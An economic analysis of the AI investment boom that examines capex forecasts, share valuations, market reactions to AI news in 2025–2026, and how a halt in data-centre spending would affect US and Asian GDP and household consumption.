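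Inderes assumes that existing use of AI could raise productivity by 0.6 percentage points, worth about $200 billion a year, and compares this benefit with $800 billion a year of investment. The comparison may be too harsh, because if productivity rose by another 0.6 points every year, the annual benefit would reach $1 trillion in the fifth year. Suppliers' revenue would still be lower than that, since customers will keep some of the benefit. Any forecast revenue that existing models don't earn has to come from models that labs have yet to build.

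In September 2025 analysts expected five hyperscalers to spend $495 billion on capex in 2027, and a year later they expected $1,131 billion, according to the slides *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026). Cahn attributes the acceleration in 2026 to AI agents that can work on long tasks. If he is right, more than half of the capex now forecast for 2027 is a response to advances that analysts had not expected a year earlier. Some of the increase must reflect higher memory chip prices, and some reflects demand from existing customers, so the share that depends on further advances is smaller. The episode shows how quickly plans can change when views of the technology change, and they could be cut just as quickly.

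### What share prices assume

Shareholders will tolerate years of low returns if they expect large profits later. The simplest formula for valuing a share relates its price to next year's payout, the return that investors require and the rate at which they expect payouts to grow for ever:

price = payout ÷ (required return − expected growth)

With a payout of $1, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, the price is 1 ÷ 0.03, or $33.33. If investors cut expected growth to 4% while current profits stay the same, the price becomes 1 ÷ 0.04, or $25, a fall of a quarter.

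| Expected growth of payouts | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for ever | $33.33 | |
| No growth for one year, then 5% for ever | $31.79 | −5% |
| 4% a year for ever | $25.00 | −25% |
| 3% a year for ever | $20.00 | −40% |
| None | $12.50 | −63% |

News that the expected advances in AI will arrive a year late should therefore lower share prices by only a few percent, while news that they will never arrive could lower prices by a third or more. The effect of a slowdown depends partly on which of these investors believe it to be. After a one-year pause, they may expect more pauses to follow, and they may also demand a higher return for the added risk, which lowers prices further.

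The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes a constant growth rate, so it fits a mature company better than Nvidia, and its results become very sensitive to small changes in expected growth as that growth approaches the required return. Expected growth also comes partly from inflation and from business unrelated to AI. The last row of the table is therefore an extreme case, not an estimate of how much shares would fall if AI stopped improving.

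People who worry about AI's dangers may still be optimistic about AI shares. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), the commentator Matthew Yglesias recalls that most of the investment advice he has received from people concerned about AI safety was to buy, including shares in Nvidia. These people and the industry's optimists disagree about whether AI will turn out well, but both expect it to become extremely powerful, which is consistent with high share prices. The opposite bet is that AI will improve too little to repay the investment.

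#### The case that earnings justify the prices

Companies at the centre of the boom make large and growing profits, unlike many internet companies in 1999. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres (Wang and Chen, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, 2026). The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had risen by more than 11% in 2026 by mid-September. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) attributes that rise mainly to growing profits. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) instead attributes the past year's gains mainly to optimism about AI.

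The two explanations overlap, because one company's AI investment is another's profit. When Google buys $6 billion of servers, the suppliers record $6 billion of sales at once, but Google spreads the cost over six years and records $1 billion in each. Their combined profits therefore jump during a boom. If Google then stops buying, the suppliers' sales disappear while Google's depreciation continues for years. A chipmaker's share price can look low relative to its current earnings and still depend almost entirely on its customers' belief in future AI.

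Wang and Chen also note that customers may order more chips than they need during a shortage to be sure of getting some. Sales would then overstate demand and drop when supply caught up. But Wang and Chen argue that high margins on scarce chips can be a normal reward for owning a bottleneck and need not be a sign of mania.

#### Tests for a bubble

In economics, a bubble is the part of a price that expected earnings cannot justify and that persists because buyers hope to resell at a higher price. Wang and Chen propose a set of tests for detecting a bubble in AI shares but do not run them, so they base their conclusion on a review of other people's evidence.

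The most direct test compares the market price P with an estimate F of what the future cash flows are worth:

residual exuberance = log P − log F

A share that trades at $100 when the estimate is $80 has a residual of 0.22. The estimate, F, depends on forecasts of AI revenue for many years ahead, so an analyst who expects rapid progress finds no bubble, while one who expects a stall finds a huge one. Any such test depends on an assumption about how far AI will advance.

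Another group of tests looks only at the pattern of prices. In an ordinary market, a high price today does not make the next rise larger. Statisticians can regress each change in price on the previous level:

change in price = α + β × previous price + other terms

If β is greater than zero, increases lead to further increases and the price grows explosively. Two versions of the test, SADF and GSADF, repeat the calculation over many periods to date the start and end of explosive growth. These tests don't require an earnings forecast, but explosive growth in earnings, such as Nvidia's, can produce the same pattern. Wang and Chen therefore suggest applying them to the price-to-sales ratio as well as the price.

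The remaining tests in the programme measure hype in news and company statements, the volume of new share sales, and whether AI revenue covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. The last test is the payback calculation from the start of this section. Wang and Chen propose calling a part of the industry a fragile bubble only when several warning signs appear together, including explosive prices, dependence on outside financing and worsening finances.

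The paper, which draws on evidence up to May 2026, describes AI as "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". It ranks private AI labs, small software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects as the most exposed, and the leading chipmakers as the least. This ranking makes sense for current profits but is less reassuring about a halt in AI progress, because the chipmakers' profits come from the spending that a halt would stop. The paper also cites Greenwood and colleagues (2019), who found that in earlier booms, steep rises in an industry's share prices made a crash more likely but did not lead to poor returns on average.

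### How labs use their computing power

The share of a lab's compute that goes to research rather than customers is a more direct measure of the bet on future models. The newest figures are from Anthropic, which spent $12.1 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, four fifths of it on research and development of future models, according to Kahn's account of the company's prospectus.

OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown for 2026. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving customers and the rest, roughly 70%, to research and training. Most of the research spending went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Research is the larger share in both companies' figures, but the figures come from different years and methods, so they can't be used to tell whether that share is rising.

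Customers pay more than the cost of the compute they use. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on compute to serve customers. If the company had stopped developing new models and kept its customers, it could have cut its compute bill by 80% and become highly profitable.

A lab that stopped training new models probably could not keep its customers for long, because they can leave with little notice and a rival's better model would give them a reason to. Part of the research budget is therefore a cost of keeping today's revenue, just as a car maker has to keep designing new cars. Some of it also makes existing models cheaper or safer to run. The effects of a slowdown depend on whether the labs stop training together. If only one stops, it loses customers to the others, but if all of them stop, each can keep its customers and save most of its compute.

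An 80% cut by the labs would reduce the world's AI computing by less than 80%, because hyperscalers also run AI in their own search engines, advertising systems and office software. Their public accounts do not show how much capacity each use takes. Labs could also offer the freed capacity to customers at lower prices. If demand responded strongly, much of the equipment would stay in use, though at lower rents. Slok's evidence on tokens is a reason to doubt such a response, since it suggests that customers are already limiting their use at current prices.

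The labs' current bills are also small compared with the hyperscalers' planned spending. Anthropic's $12.1 billion for half a year is about $24 billion at an annual rate. Even if all of that went towards repaying the cost of equipment over five years with a 10% return, it would cover only about $92 billion of equipment, compared with hyperscaler capex of $777 billion in 2026 alone. Companies are building mainly for customers and models they expect to have later, including models of their own.

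### How markets reacted to news about AI progress

Share prices provide another test. If a company's value depends on expected advances in AI, its share price should move when news changes those expectations.

#### DeepSeek, January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently needed far less computing power to train. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. The S&P 500 fell only about 1.5%, and Meta rose about 2%.

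DeepSeek's model set off a sell-off in chipmakers' shares because investors feared that AI progress might need fewer chips, even though the model was not a sign that progress was slowing. It also raised doubts about the pace of spending on infrastructure, according to Reuters. Chipmakers' share prices thus depend on investors expecting both that AI will keep improving and that each improvement will take more hardware than the last. Reuters describes the sell-off as short-lived, and the shares recovered as companies kept raising their capital spending.

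#### The call for a slowdown, September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on safety grounds for slower development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support over the weekend. US markets reopened on Monday 14 September.

The table shows that day's price changes. Most are closing figures from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), the Korean report *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026), and *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026) from the Chinese site 金融界. The figures for the four hyperscalers are from that morning and come from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

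| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Teradyne | Chip-testing equipment | −13.3% |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Arm | Chip designs | −9.7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | −7.6% |
| Marvell | Networking chips | −7.3% |
| Intel | Processors | −5.6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| Broadcom | AI and networking chips | −4.8% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4.4% |
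| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Some AI business | −2% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | −1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | +1.4% (morning) |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | almost +2% (morning) |
| Adobe | Software that AI might replace | +5.3% |
| Intuit | Software that AI might replace | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | Design software | +7.8% |

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.9%, but the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell. The gains at Alphabet and Meta seem to have lasted until the close, since communication services, the sector that contains both, ended the day up 2.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

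Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg an explanation for the split. If progress slows, hyperscalers can stop adding data centres and still earn income from the ones they have, so their cash flow rises. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Chipmakers, however, lose sales when hyperscalers build less. If he is right, investors thought existing data centres could earn money from existing models, and saw much of future construction as a response to expected advances.

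Fighting in the Middle East had also pushed the price of Brent crude oil to $105.68 a barrel that Monday, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5%. Traders put the probability of an interest rate rise that week at about 90%. Altman had said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which is a separate reason for SoftBank's fall.

Oil and interest rates poorly explain why some shares rose while others fell, though. Higher rates usually hurt all companies whose profits lie far in the future, including software companies, yet software shares rose by 5% to 8%. Choe notes that these shares had dropped earlier on fears of competition from AI. Slower AI development would help software companies and hurt chipmakers, which is consistent with the rise in software shares and the fall in chipmakers' shares.

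It is harder to say what the size of the fall means. The change in price depends on how much more likely investors thought a slowdown had become, as well as on what it would cost:

fall in price ≈ increase in probability × loss if it happens

A 5.9% fall in chip shares could equally reflect a 10-point increase in the probability of a 59% loss or a 30-point increase in the probability of a 20% loss. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no lab had announced a halt to training. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that he wanted to see orders and construction deals cancelled before he worried. Others expected Meta, Chinese labs and the rest to keep spending regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic did. These views suggest that the increase in probability was small. If so, the modest fall offers little reassurance about the effects of a real halt.

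金融界 expects hardware makers' losses to differ greatly depending on whether companies release models more slowly, stop increasing the scale of training, or cut spending on data centres. Amodei's call did not make clear which of these would follow, so traders had to guess.

The drop was also brief and not unusual. Headlines in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 record intraday falls of about 6% in the same index in July and August (*费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点*, 2026). AI shares steadied on Tuesday (WGAU, *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower*, 2026). On Wednesday the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and the Dow Jones index lost 631 points (Dittman, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*, 2026). Technology shares led a rebound on Thursday as bond yields eased (Venema, *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades*, 2026).

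By 23 September the chip index was trading at 12,433, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026). That was roughly 5% higher than before Amodei's call. Investors had either stopped expecting a slowdown or decided that other news mattered more.

#### The sell-offs of November 2026

Doubts about the AI business lowered stock prices more than the safety debate had. In the first week of November, worries about a possible slowdown for AI companies caused what WPTF's *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was* (2026) calls a "brutal sell-off", though the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all of its losses by 11 November.

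AI stocks fell again after Anthropic's stock-market debut. On 20 November Samsung fell by 7%, SK Hynix by 5.9% and SoftBank by 14.5%, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). Before the US market opened, AMD was down 6.2%, Micron 5.2% and Intel 4.5%. AMD also faced a critical report from an investor betting against its shares.

This time Meta and Microsoft fell too, each by more than 1%. Morningstar lists high financing costs, excessive spending and possible legislation among the causes. Investors also feared that Nvidia would stop backing the neoclouds that buy its chips. A hyperscaler can save money by building less when progress slows, but building less does not solve the problem if customers will not pay enough for what it has already built. The different reaction in November is consistent with that fear, although premarket prices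 are weak evidence.

Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies saw no compelling evidence that the spending boom had passed its peak. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research was more concerned about Anthropic, which he thought would need much faster revenue growth over the next two years to justify its valuation.

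## What cancelled projects would do to output

Data centres take years to plan and build, so a halt in new orders would reduce US output in stages. The first large drop in production would be mostly at factories abroad.

### From chip orders to power stations

Chip deliveries would stop first because companies order chips late in a project. GPUs arrive about half a year after a large order, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large data centre or a power plant takes two to three, though Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

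Grid power takes the longest to obtain. The average wait for a connection in the US is four years, up from 12–18 months in 2022, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Utilities spend that time on studies, equipment purchases, new lines and substations. After a halt, some utilities would still be working on connections for cancelled data centres.

These lead times imply roughly the following sequence, which is an inference and not a forecast.

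| Time after the halt | Chips and servers | Buildings | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | New orders stop, earlier orders still arrive | Work continues at open sites, few new ones start | Developers withdraw requests for connections |
| Second half-year | Deliveries run out | Builders finish or abandon half-built sites | Equipment already on order arrives |
| Second year | Mostly replacements | The last large sites open | Work continues on plants already begun |
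| Third and fourth years | New chip factories open with too few customers | Little new building | Utilities finish or drop the last connections |

Whether a company should finish a half-built site depends on the remaining cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the total cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The hardware goes in last. Epoch AI assumes that once the roof is finished, it takes about 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network before the data centre is working. A company that has spent $7 billion on a one-gigawatt building, half of the non-hardware cost, therefore still has $37 billion to pay.

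Suppose the company had expected such a site to earn $50 billion in today's money, after running costs. If it now expects $40 billion, it will not start a new site for $44 billion, but it will spend another $37 billion to finish the half-built one. If it expects $34 billion, it will abandon the half-built site and put servers only into completed buildings. Below $30 billion, it would leave even those empty.

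Companies can drop announced projects at little cost if they have not yet signed contracts for land, power or equipment. Nvidia has warned in its annual reports that customers may cancel or delay orders at short notice, but its obligations to suppliers run for years. It had committed $279 billion to supply and capacity by the summer of 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. By November its commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

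Nvidia (2026) announced one such deal, under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the base layers on which chips sit, would expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in late 2027, with the full capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028. If hyperscalers stopped ordering in early 2027, Kinsus would be partway through building a factory for chips that had no buyers.

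Anthropic's binding commitments to buy cloud computing give the hyperscalers a reason to finish data centers rather than cancel them, as long as Anthropic can pay.

### What the halt would subtract from GDP

Suppose US companies spend $100 on AI investment every quarter, and $68 of it buys hardware, the share in Epoch AI's cost estimate. Suppose also that 75% of the hardware is imported, that deliveries continue for two quarters after the halt, and that building work declines evenly to zero over eight quarters.

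| Quarter after the halt | AI investment | Imports | US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $51 | $49 |
| 1 | $96 | $51 | $45 |
| 2 | $92 | $51 | $41 |
| 3 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| 4 | $16 | $0 | $16 |
| 8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the third quarter, investment falls by $72 but US output falls by only $21. If AI investment is 1.8% of GDP, Goldman's figure for 2026, the complete halt removes about 0.9% of GDP over two years. Just under 0.4% of GDP is lost in the third quarter, or 1.5 percentage points at an annual rate, so an economy otherwise growing at 2% would report growth of 0.5%. The example is deliberately extreme. In practice, companies would keep replacing worn-out servers, and late deliveries would spread the drop over several quarters.

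#### The multiplier

The people who lose income then spend less themselves. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, describes how AI capex creates demand for components, construction materials and labour, and all of these suppliers have staff and shareholders who spend their income elsewhere. If an electrician loses $100 of pay and spends $40 less on American goods and services, the sellers lose $40 and might in turn spend $16 less:

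100 + 40 + 16 + 6.4 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ $167

The multiplier in this example is 1.67. It would be smaller if the electrician drew on savings or unemployment benefits, or cut back mostly on imported goods. If the Federal Reserve responds by cutting interest rates, other spending rises and the final loss may be smaller than the initial $100.

Some estimates imply a far larger multiplier. The investment strategist Joachim Klement, in *What if the AI boom goes into reverse*, finds that a 5% drop in US tech investment would lower GDP in the US, Britain and the euro zone by up to one percentage point within a year. Tech investment fell by 5% when the stock-market boom of the late 1960s ended and by 18.6% in the two years after 2000. But information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP in Furman's calculation for 2025, so a 5% drop is only 0.2% of GDP. Lost incomes alone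 are unlikely to turn that into a loss five times as large. Klement's estimate probably also reflects the falls in share prices and credit that came with past declines in tech investment, or recessions that had other causes.

#### Chinn's argument about imports

Menzie Chinn asked on Econbrowser in November 2026 what would happen to GDP if the boom receded. Since imports of computers and chips have roughly cancelled out investment in computers and software, he reasoned, a fall in both should also roughly cancel out. This holds only if the two have about the same multiplier:

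change in GDP = investment multiplier × change in investment − import multiplier × change in imports

Suppose investment falls by $100 billion and imports by $90 billion. If both multipliers are 1.5, GDP falls by $15 billion. If the multiplier is 1.5 for investment but 1 for imports, GDP falls by $150 billion minus $90 billion, or $60 billion.

Equal multipliers are a reasonable assumption when a US company buys a whole server from a foreign manufacturer, because Americans earn no income from making it that they could lose if the order were cancelled. The assumption is weaker for servers with Nvidia chips, because part of the import price goes to Nvidia's American staff and shareholders. Cancelled orders would also reduce foreign suppliers' incomes, so they would buy fewer American goods.

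The size of the offset is also uncertain. Chinn's import figures cover all computers and semiconductors, including laptops for households and chips for other industries, which companies would keep importing after an AI bust. His investment figures leave out data-centre construction, which is mostly domestic. Both choices probably overstate the offset. Chinn treats the calculation as a starting point. He expects falling share prices to slow consumer spending, though not by enough to make GDP shrink. He adds that disorderly markets would create uncertainty that reduces demand further, and he is unsure of the overall outcome.

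### The case for a slowdown without a recession

Capital Economics expects a pullback in AI investment to slow US growth without causing a recession, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Stephen Brown, its chief North America economist, argues that the adjustment would be gradual because current projects take a long time to build and would continue after plans for new ones weakened. Much of the hardware comes from overseas, and technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have few to lay off. His colleague Neil Shearing estimates that a pullback could take about 0.3 percentage points off GDP growth. He points out that American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom, and that bank debt played a larger role in the housing crisis of the 2000s.

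The forecast depends on businesses and households continuing to buy more AI services. If they do, builders can expect a half-finished data centre to earn more than it costs to complete. A credit squeeze or a limit on new sites could leave that demand intact. But if companies cut their spending because customers would not pay for AI, Brown's argument about construction times would fail. He lists falling share prices, tighter financing and restrictions on data centres as separate risks. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa is already seeking a pause on new data-centre construction.

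Shearing's 0.3-point figure also seems to be for something milder than a halt. If AI spending merely levelled off, economic growth would lose the roughly 0.4 points that AI spending added, net of imports, in 2025. Capital Economics itself forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and decline in 2028, a year before market analysts expect hyperscaler capex to decline.

In *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?* (2026), Morningstar economist Preston Caldwell reports that tech-related investment contributed 1.1 percentage points of the 2.3% average economic growth in the first three quarters of 2026, before subtracting imports. He thinks the loss from a spending crunch would still be small enough for the Federal Reserve to offset with lower interest rates, and that the worst case would resemble the mild recession of 2001.

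The Fed has room to cut rates, but inflation might stop it from doing so quickly. It raised rates in September 2026, and in November EconoTimes ran a headline that a larger increase in December was in focus. According to *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报* (冯, 2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics warns that persistent inflation could leave central banks with almost no room for a rescue. An AI bust would itself relieve some of the pressure on prices, particularly for memory chips, but central bankers would need several months of data to be sure.

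Others expect worse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, noted in June 2026 that earlier investment booms, from the canals of the 1830s to the dot-coms, ended in a reversal of investment and a recession, according to HSBC's *Trade without AI*. Barclays strategists think that if the AI trade is unwinding, the other two supports of the US economy, consumers and company profits, are "irrelevant", according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds* (2026). That is too strong a claim about GDP, which is mostly consumption. It is more plausible as a claim that the three supports are closely connected, since AI supplies part of the profits and much of the stock-market wealth.

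### Would other industries use what AI released?

In September 2026, a reader asked Yglesias whether an international agreement to slow AI would sink the economy. Like Furman, he objected to simply subtracting data-centre construction from GDP growth, because the workers, electricity and capital that AI now uses would not otherwise sit idle.

There is some evidence for this in the bond market. Ten-year government yields fell by about 0.4 percentage points in the month after their early-October peak, as investors lowered their expectations for AI spending. *There Are Three Paths Forward for the AI Boom* (Caldwell, 2026) takes this as support for the common view that AI had been the main reason yields had risen. It predicts that a crash in AI spending would lower rates further. Cheaper mortgages and business loans would then encourage the investment that AI had displaced.

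Companies, however, pay the government yield plus a spread for the risk of default, and spreads widen when lenders are frightened. If yields fall by 1 percentage point and spreads widen by 1.5, a manufacturer's borrowing rate rises by half a point. In Oxford Economics' simulation of an AI downturn, wider spreads on corporate bonds damage investment unrelated to AI. Reallocating capital would therefore work better after an orderly slowdown than after a financial panic.

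Electricity would also be slow to shift to other uses. Existing data centres would keep running, so a halt in building would free little power at first. It would free places in the queue for grid connections, as well as turbines and transformers on order, which waiting factories could use. But a power plant intended for a remote data-centre campus would need another large customer nearby or a new transmission line.

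Location is also a problem for construction workers. Companies plan gigawatt sites in states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. GfxSpeak reports that Nvidia has offered up to $105 billion of credit support tied to a single OpenAI campus in Ohio. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would not open until January 2028, so a halt in 2027 would leave the campus half-built.

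Small places near data center sites depend on construction far more than whole states do. The non-hardware costs of a gigawatt data center are $14 billion, or $7 billion a year over two years. If a fifth of that were spent locally, it would be $1.4 billion a year, which is less than a thousandth of the Texas economy but possibly more than everything else a rural county produces. If electricians move to another state when the work ends, the hotels and restaurants that served them cannot follow.

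Even where workers and money can move, new projects need designs, permits and finance before construction starts. Spending on AI hardware could collapse within three quarters, while spending on housing and factories might take a year or more to respond to lower interest rates. Yglesias's argument is therefore stronger for GDP several years after a halt than for GDP in the first year.

#### What weak investment elsewhere implies

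Business investment outside AI is already weak, and economists disagree about how much AI is to blame. Pantheon Macroeconomics calculated that US corporate investment in equipment would be negative without AI spending, and called the decline "worryingly broad-based" (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

If AI caused the weakness in other investment by raising interest rates and costs, that investment should recover once AI spending falls, as Yglesias expects. If tariffs, weak demand or uncertainty caused it, few companies would be waiting to hire workers from cancelled AI projects. The breadth of the decline doesn't show which explanation is right, because high interest rates also hurt many industries at once. But Pantheon reported the weakness in February 2026, before most of that year's rise in bond yields, so that rise cannot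 be the whole explanation. Other industries would probably use some of the resources released by AI projects, but not all of them or immediately.

### Losses in Taiwan and South Korea

A fall in imports would offset part of the loss to US GDP, but it would also reduce other countries' exports. Shearing expects a pullback to hurt mainly the economies that supply equipment, above all Taiwan and South Korea. These two, along with the US and China, have had most of the gains so far, and Capital Economics finds that AI has contributed only modestly to growth elsewhere.

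Taiwan's economy grew by 12.7% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and net exports accounted for nearly all of it, according to Haver Analytics. If those exports stopped rising, most of that growth would disappear. Pantheon Macroeconomics' *Emerging Asia Monitor* (2026) judges that Taiwan's traditional industries could not cushion a fall in AI demand.

Semiconductors made up 49% of South Korea's exports in October 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Doubts on AI investment to test Korean economy*). Samsung and SK Hynix have sold their entire output of high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, until at least the end of 2027, which gives them some protection if hyperscalers honour their orders. The rest of the economy offers less protection, since private consumption fell by 0.2% in the third quarter. The government is also exposed, because it expects tax revenue to rise by 28% in 2026 as a result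 of the chip boom and has proposed a 12.8% increase in spending for 2027.

South Korea's central bank has modelled a slowdown in American AI capital spending in 2027. In its pessimistic scenario, chip prices fall by 10%, chip exports come in $50–100 billion below forecast, and GDP growth is about 0.4 percentage points lower, 冯 reports. That is mild for a country whose chip exports in the first 20 days of October were more than three times as high as a year earlier. A halt in spending would reduce the number of chips sold as well as their price.

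The losses would spread along the supply chain to the countries that assemble servers and make chip-making machines. American spending on computers has raised exports from Mexico and Vietnam as well as Taiwan, according to Oxford Economics. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2026) simulates a disappointment in hyperscaler capex in which Korean shares fall 52%, compared with 13% for shares worldwide. European makers of chip equipment are also among the hardest hit in that scenario.

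AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, expects the region to grow by 4.0% in 2027. *AMRO最新展望* (高, 2026) reports that growth would be 2.5% if global tech investment slowed to its 2024 level. Excluding the pandemic, that would be the lowest rate since the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s. It is also lower than the 2.8% AMRO projects if the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the region's oil, stayed closed for a long time.

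## How a fall in share prices would reach household spending

Consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of US GDP, so even a small percentage cut by households could cost as much output as a halt to data-centre building. Falling share prices could cause such a cut through the wealth effect, the change in household spending caused by a change in the value of what households own. Economists usually estimate it with one multiplication:

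change in yearly spending = change in wealth × spending per extra dollar of wealth

The last term is the marginal propensity to consume, or MPC. If the MPC is 3 cents on the dollar and a household's shares lose $100,000 of their value, the household spends $3,000 less a year for as long as its wealth stays lower.

### The Banque de France estimate

American consumption grew by 2.1% in 2025 despite tariffs and high inflation. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026) attributes about half of that growth to rising household wealth. Bigot and Espic, economists at the French central bank, argue that wealthier households feel they have more to spend in the long run, can borrow more easily and need to save less for emergencies.

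Bigot and Espic used an error-correction model, a regression with two parts. The first describes a long-run relationship between consumption, income and wealth. The second explains quarterly consumption growth by changes in income, government transfers, household credit, unemployment and the S&P 500, and by the tendency of consumption to return to the long-run relationship after moving away from it. They fitted the model to quarterly data from 1990 to 2019 and used it to break down consumption growth in later years.

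Bigot and Espic's figure of one half covers all household wealth, including homes, though shares supplied about two thirds of the increase in 2025. On Econbrowser, Menzie Chinn describes it as the effect of share wealth alone and says the paper gives an MPC of about 2.7 cents per dollar. The paper gives no such figure, but it cites a Federal Reserve staff note that does. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), estimates an MPC of 2.7 cents for all household wealth since 2012. The 2.7-cent estimate may therefore be too high for shares alone.

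An effect of 2.7 cents of extra spending per dollar of share gains fits the claim about 2025 reasonably well. Household shareholdings rose by $9.3 trillion that year, which at that rate implies $251 billion of extra spending, a little over 1% of consumer spending before adjusting for inflation. Scotiabank also finds a large effect. In its model, the rally that began in late 2023 had raised US GDP by about 1.2% by the third quarter of 2025, partly by making finance easier to obtain.

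Other economists find a much smaller effect. If wealth added one percentage point to consumption growth, it added about 0.7 points to GDP growth. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, estimates that it added only 0.1 points to GDP growth in 2025. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by investingLive (2025), estimate that changes in share and house prices took 0.2 points off annualised consumption growth in the second quarter of 2025 and added 0.3 points in the third.

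### From a $3 trillion loss to a 35% fall

Chinn considers what would happen if share prices failed to recover in the last quarter of 2026 and households lost $3 trillion. With his MPC, the effect on spending is:

$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion a year

This is about 0.25% of GDP. Consumption had grown by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter, so Chinn does not expect GDP to shrink.

However, the $3 trillion loss in Chinn's case is only about 4% of households' shareholdings. Households owned $74.0 trillion of shares at the end of June 2026, either directly or through mutual funds, life insurance and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). In mid-November, the S&P 500 was already about 5% below its recent high, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026).

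Share prices depend on profits expected many years ahead, so disappointment about AI could push them much lower. Capital Economics forecasts that the S&P 500 will end 2027 about 17% below its early October 2026 peak (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026) examine hypothetical falls of 25%, 35% and 50%. They count five declines of more than 25% since the mid-20th century, and note that share prices relative to long-run earnings are approaching the dot-com peak.

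The table applies Chinn's 2.7 cents to larger falls. It uses a GDP of $32.5 trillion, calculated by dividing the Federal Reserve's figure for total debt by its ratio of that debt to GDP.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Cut in yearly spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Chinn's case) | $3.0tn | $81bn | 0.25% |
| 20% | $14.8tn | $400bn | 1.2% |
| 35% | $25.9tn | $699bn | 2.2% |

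Some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, so the initial effect on US output would be slightly smaller. But the multiplier would enlarge the loss. *Surging equities and the trickle-up economy* (2026), by the consulting firm RSM, allows for this by multiplying the direct effect by about 1.75. That would turn the 1.2% in the table into just over 2%, unless the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in response.

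Household shareholdings also include stakes in private companies, many of them family businesses. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* values this closely held equity at $15.6 trillion, but its owners have no market price to watch. If households own nearly all of it and ignore changes in its estimated value, the 35% case reduces their spending by 1.7% of GDP instead of 2.2%.

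### A crash the size of the dot-com bust

Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, published the best-known estimate of a larger crash in *The Economist* in October 2025. She calculated that a crash as large as the dot-com crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, equal to about 70% of US GDP in 2024. She expected this to reduce consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, not counting any fall in investment. Foreign investors could lose another $15 trillion.

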